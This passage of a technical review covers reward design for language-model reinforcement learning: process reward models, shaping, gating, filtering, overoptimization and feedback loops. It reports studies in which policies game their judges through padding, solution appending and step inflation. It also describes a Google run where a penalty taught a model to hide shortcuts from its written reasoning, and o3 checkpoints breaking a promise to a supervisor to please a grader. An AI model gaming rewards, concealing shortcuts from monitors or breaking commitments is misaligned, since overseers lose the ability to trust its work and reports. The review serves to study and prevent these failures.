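| Average | $r+\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | 1.8 | 0.8 |
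| Minimum | $r+\min_t s_t$ | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Potential-based shaping | $r+\sum_t(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Filtering | $r$, on selected answers | 1 | 0 |
| Gating | $r\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fading | $r+\lambda\sum_t s_t$, with $\lambda$ falling from 1 to 0 | 4.2 → 1 | 9.6 → 0 |

In the shaping row, $\Phi_t$ is the PRM's score after step $t$, except that it is 0.5 for the bare prompt and zero once the answer is finished.

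### Adding the step scores

With addition, the wrong answer outscores the correct one because its two extra steps add more reward than being correct does. Reducing the weight on the step scores only means that a wrong answer must be longer to outscore the correct one. Here the wrong answer scores higher at any weight above 0.16, and a longer one would do so at a lower weight. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer runs and delay finishing. In a training example from *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed step scores learned to write only "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, and never solved the problem.

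Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but padding can still raise the average. If three of four steps score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.75. Adding eight trivial steps that each score 1 raises it to 0.92. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added the average step score to the outcome reward when training three models on mathematics. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower than with outcome-only training, and the answers filled up with verbose, repetitive steps.

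Rahman and colleagues found three exploits when they trained policies against their ScalePRM models. They had no trusted outcome check, so the final verdict also came from the PRM.

- **Solution appending.** The policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks. Two of the three reward models reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.
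- **Step inflation.** When 40% of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training later took 39.
- **Step reduction.** Another rule divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy put its whole solution into a single step, which earned the full reward.

With the format requirement in place, a policy trained only on the PRM's final verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked answers. In that experiment, a learned score worked well as a reward when it didn't depend directly on the number of steps.

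Adding step rewards to the outcome reward can also work if the step check is exact. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic problems for which software could verify every step. Basing 80% of the reward on the step check and 20% on the final answer improved accuracy on problems harder than those in training. Their step score was the share of required steps that the model got right, so unnecessary steps did not raise it.

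### Taking the weakest step

*Stop Summation* proposes a method called PURE, which values an answer by its lowest step score. It does this by rescaling each score:

$$s_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_t/T}}{\sum_k e^{-s_k/T}}\,s_t.$$

When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the rescaled scores add up to roughly the minimum score, which extra steps can't raise. In the paper's example, this rule made every step of a flawed solution less likely and had the largest effect on the first wrong step.

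The minimum is sensitive to a single mistaken score. If the PRM has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving each correct step a low score, a correct 4-step answer has a 19% chance of getting at least one low score, and a correct 12-step answer has a 46% chance. The policy could therefore learn to skip useful steps.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. The developer assigns each state a potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the potential could be the PRM's latest score. Each step then earns the change in potential:

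$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If $\gamma$ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is $\Phi_n-\Phi_0$. In the example, the first step of each answer earns 0.3, the middle steps earn nothing and the last step loses 0.8. Both answers lose 0.5 in total, so the correct one still leads by exactly 1.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added step reward can change the best policy in some task. This explains some well-known failures. In one, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

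The theorem has several conditions:

- The task must be a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The shaping term and the overall return must use the same discount factor, as *Length Value Model* (2026) notes. If the developer sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 in the shaping term but adds up rewards without discounting, the 4-step answer loses an extra 0.024 and the 12-step answer 0.088.
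- The final potential must be zero when episodes have a finite length, according to a 2017 result cited in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). If the PRM's last score remains, the total includes its verdict on the finished answer, and the policy can learn to write whichever wrong answers the PRM rates highly.

*Length Value Model* also recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that this isn't necessary. The proof requires changing potentials to cancel as fixed ones do, which happens if the value subtracted on leaving a state is the same value that was added on entering it. Updating the PRM between answers is therefore safe.

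The theorem concerns the best possible policy and does not cover how quickly training finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from useful attempts. Shaping also preserves any faults in the outcome reward.

With GRPO, shaping has no effect if the algorithm receives only each answer's total reward, because shaping shifts every answer to a prompt by the same constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The step scores matter only if the developer assigns credit to each step separately. If each step receives credit for all the rewards from that point on and $\gamma = 1$, step $t$ gets $r-\Phi_{t-1}$, so after the first step, each step gets +0.2 in the correct answer and −0.8 in the wrong one. The potential doesn't depend on what the policy writes next,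 so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The subtraction makes the updates less noisy if the PRM is accurate, but can make them noisier if it isn't. *TACO* (2026), which applies a similar step reward to tool-using agents, claims no exact guarantee because GRPO standardizes rewards within groups.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that keep explicit estimates of each action's value, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential to set the initial estimates. Noisy scores used as the potential therefore act as a prior that the trusted outcomes revise.

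### Step rewards derived from outcomes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid step labels altogether in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, which introduces a method called PRIME. They train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and compare it with a fixed reference model. Each token $y_t$ (a word or part of a word) earns

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

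These token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and training fits that score to the outcome check. Each token's reward is therefore part of a prediction of whether the answer is correct. A 12-step answer gets a higher total than a 4-step one only if its predicted probability of being correct is higher.

Unlike with shaping, PRIME's step rewards add up to different totals for different answers, so errors in its predictions can mislead the policy. To limit these errors, PRIME keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest answers and their checked outcomes. This also addresses DeepSeek's concern about the resources needed for retraining, since new outcome labels are easy to get. Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only learning with 40% as many training steps.

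### Filtering the answers

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses step scores only to choose which answers to train on. The policy generates more answers than training will use, and PROF selects a subset with roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. It keeps the correct answers with the highest average step scores, after penalizing those with only one step or too many steps. One version picks the wrong answers at random. Another is meant to keep those with the lowest step scores, although the paper's printed formula, read literally, would keep the highest. GRPO then trains the policy on the selected answers using the outcome reward alone.

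The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Outcome only | Average step score added | PROF, correct answers filtered | PROF, both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the correct answers helped all three models, but filtering both correct and incorrect answers made the Llama model slightly worse. PROF worked with a weaker PRM too, and the 7B model scored 50.5–51.0% in that setup. PROF uses extra compute to generate and score answers that it then discards, but Ye and colleagues found that it still beat ordinary GRPO when both used the same amount of compute.

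The filter is quite imprecise. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the 7B model's correct answers before training. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the answers with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. About 18% of the remaining correct answers still had flawed reasoning. After training, 6% of correct test answers had flawed reasoning with PROF, and 8% with GRPO.

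PROF has to rank correct and wrong answers separately. When Ye and colleagues ranked them together, the filter removed too many wrong answers and performed worst of the filtering methods. They suggest that wrong answers often contain several correct steps, which raise those answers' average scores.

### Gating by the outcome

A gate gives credit for good steps only when the final answer is correct. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) uses one to train agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on different regions. The reward is the outcome, 0 or 1, multiplied by a score for the quality of the search. An AI judge produces the score by comparing the search with a record of how a person searched the same image.

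The human records supplied most of the benefit. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, average accuracy was 34.0% with outcome-only training, 36.4% with the gated judge alone and 44.3% when the judge was also given the human records. When the researchers matched records to the wrong questions, accuracy fell to 28.6%. With three other models, HaPRL also beat outcome-only training by 2.5 to 6.3 points.

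Chen and colleagues argue that outcome-only training makes search worse, because accuracy on their hardest test rose from 6.6% to 8.5% (a relative gain of 28.6%) while the judge's score for search quality fell. The evidence is weak because these accuracies are consistent with 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106, and the quality scores cover only those answers.

A gate prevents wrong answers from earning step credit, but under GRPO it can still discourage correct ones. Suppose a group contains two correct answers with step scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and one wrong answer. Their gated rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and their advantages are +1.41, −0.58 and −0.83. Training then makes the correct answer that scored 0.1 less likely, even if the PRM scored it too low.

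Reserving part of the reward for correctness helps. *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, gives every correct answer at least 0.6 and uses step quality for the other 0.4. In the same group, the advantages become +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. *StructReward* (2026) uses a similar formula. But when every answer in a group is correct, the step scores alone determine the advantages, and GRPO's standardization can turn small, meaningless score differences into large updates.

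*H²R* also compares gates of different strictness. Accuracy was 45.7% with the full gate, 41.3% with a softer one and 39.1% with none. All three figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 46, so the full gate's lead may be only two or three problems. Without a gate, 34% of wrong answers had high step scores.

### When every attempt fails

The main objection to gating is that it gives no guidance when it would help most. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem. Outcome-only training has the same weakness, but gating also discards step scores that could have helped.

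Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reverse the gate. VeriGate uses the outcome reward whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and step scores only when every answer is wrong. In that case, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones,

$$c_t=\sum_{k=t}^{n}s_k,$$

which the method then standardizes across all the steps in the group. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

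| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Outcome, with the product of step scores when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

VeriGate beats outcome-only training by 3.0 points with the smaller model and 1.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO with no step scores, reached 26.6% on AMC.

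Summing later scores also brings back the advantage for long answers. Suppose the 4-step answer were wrong too, so that VeriGate switched to step scores. The first step of the 12-step answer would get an advantage of +1.86, while every step of the 4-step answer would get a negative advantage. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages in their method stay the same if all the sums in a group rise by the same amount. But raising every *step score* by 0.1 adds 1.2 to the 12-step answer's total and only 0.4 to the 4-step answer's, so the proof doesn't rule out step inflation.

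It is also unclear how much the fallback helps on the hardest problems. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on problems that still earned no reward after one pass through the data, the outcome reward stayed near zero with or without VeriGate. VeriGate relies on PRMs for hard problems, where they are less accurate.

Another reply is to choose problems that the policy can sometimes solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on experiments with one or a few GPUs, suggests training on worked examples first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and adding a correctness gate once the policy starts exploiting that credit.

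### Fading the step reward out

A developer can also use step rewards early in training, then gradually remove them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this with agents that edit film trailers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 50 updates and used Gemini 3.8 Flash to score every turn. GRPO standardized the outcome and turn scores separately, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 on the turn scores. In one run $\lambda$ stayed fixed, and in another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

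| Training | Runs cut off | Tool calls per run | Score on longest task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 61 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed step reward | 44.1% | 166 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Fading step reward | 6.2% | 100 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept gathering evidence until it used up its budget, often without delivering an edit. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its outcome rewards fell. This happened even though the method compared each turn only with turns at the same position in other attempts, so extra turns did not automatically earn more. The judge may have approved each inspection separately without accounting for the shrinking budget.

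Fading the reward preserved much of its early benefit. The improvement over outcome-only training was largest on Fine Cut, the longest task, where the untrained model's attempts contained a more even mix of good and bad turns than on other tasks. An outcome reward gives the good and bad turns in an attempt the same credit. On the three shorter tasks, the fading reward did about as well as the outcome reward alone.

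The experiment favours the fading reward in two ways. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after watching the fixed-weight run decline, but a developer with a new task would not know the right moment in advance. The largest gain was also on Fine Cut, which had the least trustworthy outcome measure because its score came entirely from another AI judge.

In a similar test in HaPRL, Chen and colleagues trained one agent with the gated reward and another with the outcome reward alone, both on 400 prompts, then trained both on 600 more with only the outcome reward. The second stage raised the gated agent's accuracy by 6.1 points and the other agent's by 0.9. Chen and colleagues say the first stage lasted one pass through the data, but five of the gated agent's six scores after that stage are identical to those reported elsewhere for three passes. The two agents may therefore have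 had unequal training before the second stage.

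## Reward hacking and error propagation

Accuracy and Youden's index are averages over a particular set of answers. Training changes the answers the policy gives, favouring those the judge overrates. A judge that scores well on the developer's 10,000 programs can therefore be inaccurate on the programs the policy writes later.

### Why average accuracy doesn't protect a reward

Suppose again that the judge passes a wrong program exactly when it has a recognizable feature, such as long, confident comments. 30% of the wrong programs have this feature, so $J$ is still 0.6. But each of them earns a reward of 1.0, while a correct program earns 0.9 on average, because the judge fails one correct program in ten at random.

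The damage depends on how hard the developer optimizes. With a KL penalty of size $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's average reward. Of the programs the original policy writes, 60% are correct, 12% are wrong and have the feature, and 28% are wrong without it.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Judge's pass rate | Correct programs | Correct programs if errors were random | $J$ on the policy's own programs |
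|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 76% | 83% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 65% | 99.8% | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 40% | over 99.9% | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 3% | over 99.9% | −0.10 |

Light optimization helps because it mostly removes wrong programs that the judge can recognize. Further optimization replaces correct programs with wrong ones that have the feature. The pass rate rises throughout, so the developer doesn't see the decline.

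The last column shows why an early measurement of the judge can mislead. The judge hasn't changed, but nearly all the remaining wrong programs are of the kind it passes. A positive $J$ is enough for learning when errors are random, but $J$ has to be positive on the answers the policy is writing now.

The judge's random failures do little harm alone, but here they let wrong programs outscore correct ones. If the judge instead failed a recognizable tenth of the correct programs, the policy could learn to avoid those. The other correct programs would tie at 1.0 with the wrong programs that have the feature, and heavy optimization would end with about 82% correct programs rather than almost none.

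### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, but the larger model's score peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the larger model's score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

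$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{c_1/c_2-1}$. The constants depend on the proxy, and larger proxies trained on more labels gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Today's models need fewer labels, but the result is a warning against training a reward model on 200 reviews alone and then optimizing hard against it.

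Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained with DPO and similar methods got worse as they moved further from their starting point, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

Accuracy can decline for a long time before anyone notices. Verma mentions a run in which it fell for 1,302 steps while the reward climbed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its model to admit ignorance. Reflection first used five levels of reward, with confident correct answers at the top and confident wrong ones at the bottom. A judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit that. Reflection then switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also told the judge to treat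 a hedged answer as declining and to penalize responses that offered several answers.

### How a rare exploit escapes a trusted sample

The feature in the example is common enough for the 200 reviews to reveal it. But if a different exploit appears in only 0.1% of the original answers, a random sample of 200 will probably contain no examples of it. The developer will then conclude that the judge has no such weakness, and training can make the exploit common.

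*Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that show the behaviour, and let $g$ be its reward advantage over other answers, in standard deviations within a group. With a constant $k$ for the training recipe, the log-odds of the behaviour, $L$, change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\pi}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2.$$

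This has the same shape as Rad and colleagues' formula for correct answers. Because the rate depends on $\pi^2$, a rare behaviour spreads very slowly at first and then very fast. If $g$ stays constant, an exploit that starts at 0.1% follows this course:

| Share of the time needed to reach half of all answers | Answers with the exploit | Chance that 200 fresh reviews include one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 18% |
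| 50% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 88% |
| 99% | 13% | over 99.9% |

If the process takes 1,000 training steps, the exploit goes from about 1% to half of all answers in the last 100 steps. A developer who reviews a new sample every 500 steps could miss it at step 500 and then find it in half of the answers at step 1,000. The formula treats the behaviour as a single choice that the policy makes more or less often. An exploit might spread faster in a real network, because learning it on one problem can make it more likely on others.

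Reflection fitted the constant to one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a forecast that used only the best reward available from repeated attempts. With the same constant, Reflection predicted whether changes to the reward would suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. But it estimated $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of answers before training. With eight answers per group, that is a few hundred answers, and a sample of that size would usually miss an exploit present in 0.1% of answers.

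### Fresh trusted labels

The remedy is to spread the reviews over training and take them from the current policy's answers. Christiano's 2016 correction does this automatically, because experts review a random 2% of what the policy writes. At first, when an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, reviewers see it only once per 50,000 answers written. As it spreads, they see it more often, and each time the correction cancels the reward from about 49 unreviewed cases.

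*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new human comparisons of its latest models' answers about once a week and retrained both the reward model and the policy. In a test with equal numbers of labels, people preferred the policy whose reward model had learned partly from the newer comparisons. The answers in those comparisons were also better and more varied, so correcting exploits may not explain the whole gain.

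PRIME derives step rewards from outcome checks. Cui and colleagues found that its scorer became less accurate on the policy's answers during training when they left it fixed, but more accurate when they kept updating it with new outcomes.

Reflection updates its judge instead. When a program passes its tests, a second judge inspects the final code for known kinds of cheating, such as modified tests or hard-coded outputs. If it finds any, the program gets no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection added new kinds of cheating to the judge's instructions as the policy discovered them, and it removed some of the tasks that allowed them. For office work such as reports and spreadsheets, it also looked for exploits before training by giving an AI attacker the scoring rules and asking it to earn credit without doing the job. One judge applied the rules, and another decided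 whether the result achieved the task's real purpose. Disagreement between them suggested that a policy could exploit the task. Reflection doesn't report what happens without these measures, so their effect is unknown.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

A judge that looks for cheating is also a noisy signal, and a policy can learn to avoid detection instead of cheating less. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini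 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working well. The mechanism is the same as in the running example. Two attempts with the same shortcut earn different rewards if only one mentions it, so training favours attempts that don't mention it.

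In a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This supports Google's explanation, but it was one small run that wasn't part of any released model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Reflection follows the same rule. It monitors the reasoning for signs of cheating but shows its judge only the finished code.

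### Learning from a cue instead of the task

A policy can learn the wrong behavior even from a perfectly accurate reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions.

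They explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure a trait in an answer, such as agreement with the suggestion, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes the answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait spreads if it tends to accompany rewarded answers, whether or not it causes the reward. More trusted labels from the same kind of prompt would not help, since the labels were already right. The developer needs more prompts in which the suggestion is wrong.

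The judge's approval is itself such a cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches models to do what they think their grader wants, even when their users or developers want something else. Pleasing the grader and pleasing users or developers lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what developers intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two motives. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse.

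This method was applied to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
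|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed about the grader. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's preferences influenced the model's choices more as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

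The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two. The method also has some trouble recognizing models that favour users. A model that Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained to favour users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets.

Training on exploitable tasks increased models' shift toward the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers one explanation for why such habits spread. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

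When a developer's judge is noisy, a policy that reasons about the judge is a worse problem than ordinary reward hacking, because it can look for new exploits instead of finding only those it already produces by chance. The developer should at least wait until the policy has written its answers before choosing which ones experts will review, so that the policy can't behave well only on those.

### When models label for other models

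Errors can spread without a policy searching for them. Suppose the developer trains a new judge on the old one's 10,000 verdicts. The new judge can't predict which correct programs the old one failed at random, so with enough data it gives all of them a 90% chance of passing. With a cutoff of 50%, it passes every correct program, but also every wrong program with the feature. Its accuracy is 88%, up from the old judge's 82%, and its $J$ is 0.7, up from 0.6.

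The new judge is better by both measures, but the same exploit still works. A third judge trained on the second one's verdicts would be identical to the second. Retraining removes errors that look random but keeps those that follow a pattern, so a rising average can hide confirmation bias. In pseudo-labelling, confirmation bias is a model's tendency to become more confident in mistakes it has labelled as correct.

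Zhu and Kang attribute part of the damage from training a model on its own wrong answers to a feedback loop. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell by 9%, and its responses became shorter. A model with less varied outputs is less likely to produce the right answers that could correct it.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote answers, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO, so each round changed both how it answered and how it judged. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the training may have strengthened a preference for length that the model shared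 with GPT-4.

### What trusted labels do to the loop

Many pipelines have the policy write several answers, keep the ones a judge prefers, and train on those. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. The effect grows with the number of answers. In their experiments, however, most of the changes seemed to come from training on the model's own outputs rather than from selection.

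In the running example, one round of keeping only the programs that pass lowers the share of wrong programs from 40% to 18%. All the remaining wrong programs contain the exploit, and their share has risen from 12% to 18%. In every later round, a correct program survives with probability 0.9, while one with the exploit always survives. Suppose the experts also review a random share of the passed programs in each round and remove the wrong ones, and the policy then learns to reproduce the remaining mix exactly.

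| Rounds | Correct, no reviews | Correct, 2% reviewed | Correct, 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 85% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 64% | 68% | 94% |
| 20 | 38% | 48% | 98% |

Experts must catch the exploit in more than 10% of the programs that contain it, because the judge wrongly fails 10% of correct programs and a program with the exploit has to be less likely to survive than a correct one. If each review affects only one program, reviewing 2% of programs slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The developer can get more from the same reviews by giving each correction the weight of 50 programs, as the debiasing methods do, or by training the judge to recognize the exploit.

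Few such loops have been measured, and the results don't all fit this calculation. A little supervision from real answers was enough in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, but true labels for a random 20% of problems did not prevent the collapse that Gupta and Joshi describe. This is likely because the labels covered the same problems throughout, so the policy's answers to the other 80% were never checked. In the calculation, the experts draw a new sample every round.

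### Targets, regularizers and priors

No published experiment seems to use the same judge and the same trusted labels in all three ways, optimize a policy, and compare the resulting reward hacking. The closest is Frankel and colleagues' comparison of ABC-Align with other methods. They didn't test training on the noisy labels first and the trusted ones afterwards, and they measured accuracy on held-out examples, not how well a reward holds up under heavy optimization.

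The danger is clearest in experiments that use a noisy signal as the target. Gao and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Google all observed policies that raised the measured reward at the expense of what it was meant to measure. Correcting for average error rates doesn't help, because GRPO cancels a constant correction. Debiasing with fresh reviews should, on average, remove the incentive to exploit the signal, but the DDPO and ABC-Align experiments didn't test it against a policy that was actively finding exploits.

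Theory is more favourable to regularizers as long as the trusted signal covers every answer. Suppose the judge's score has weight $w$ in the reward and a trusted check has weight $1-w$. A correct program receives $1-0.1w$ on average and a wrong one with the exploit receives $w$, so the exploit scores higher only if the judge has more than 91% of the weight. With 200 reviews, most answers have no trusted check. A scorer trained on those reviews has to replace it, and the penalty pulls that scorer toward the judge's mistakes on the answers where the reviews provide the least information.

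Most experimental evidence on regularizers concerns other kinds of penalty. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty toward the starting policy did not improve the true score at a given distance from that policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, which limits overoptimization but doesn't make the reward more accurate. Africa and Mani's consistency training shows that a penalty can also strengthen a model's fault when the penalty's target has the same fault.

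Using the judge only as a prior means it stops rewarding exploits once the second stage begins. If the later reward is trusted, incorrect programs that exploit the judge get no reward, and training makes them rarer. The first stage can still do lasting harm. It may leave the policy with so few correct attempts at some problems that the trusted reward has nothing to reinforce, and it may teach habits that the later reward doesn't measure. The experiments on weak labels suggest that a modest number of trusted labels can undo many of the early errors, if the trusted labels contradict those errors.

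Højmark and colleagues found that models that had learned to reward hack paid more attention to the grader on tasks outside that training. The first stage may therefore teach a model to focus on the grader as well as to make particular mistakes. Højmark and colleagues suggest that later training could then change the model's estimate of what the grader rewards without changing its tendency to seek the grader's approval. They did not test whether a second stage with trusted rewards removes that tendency.
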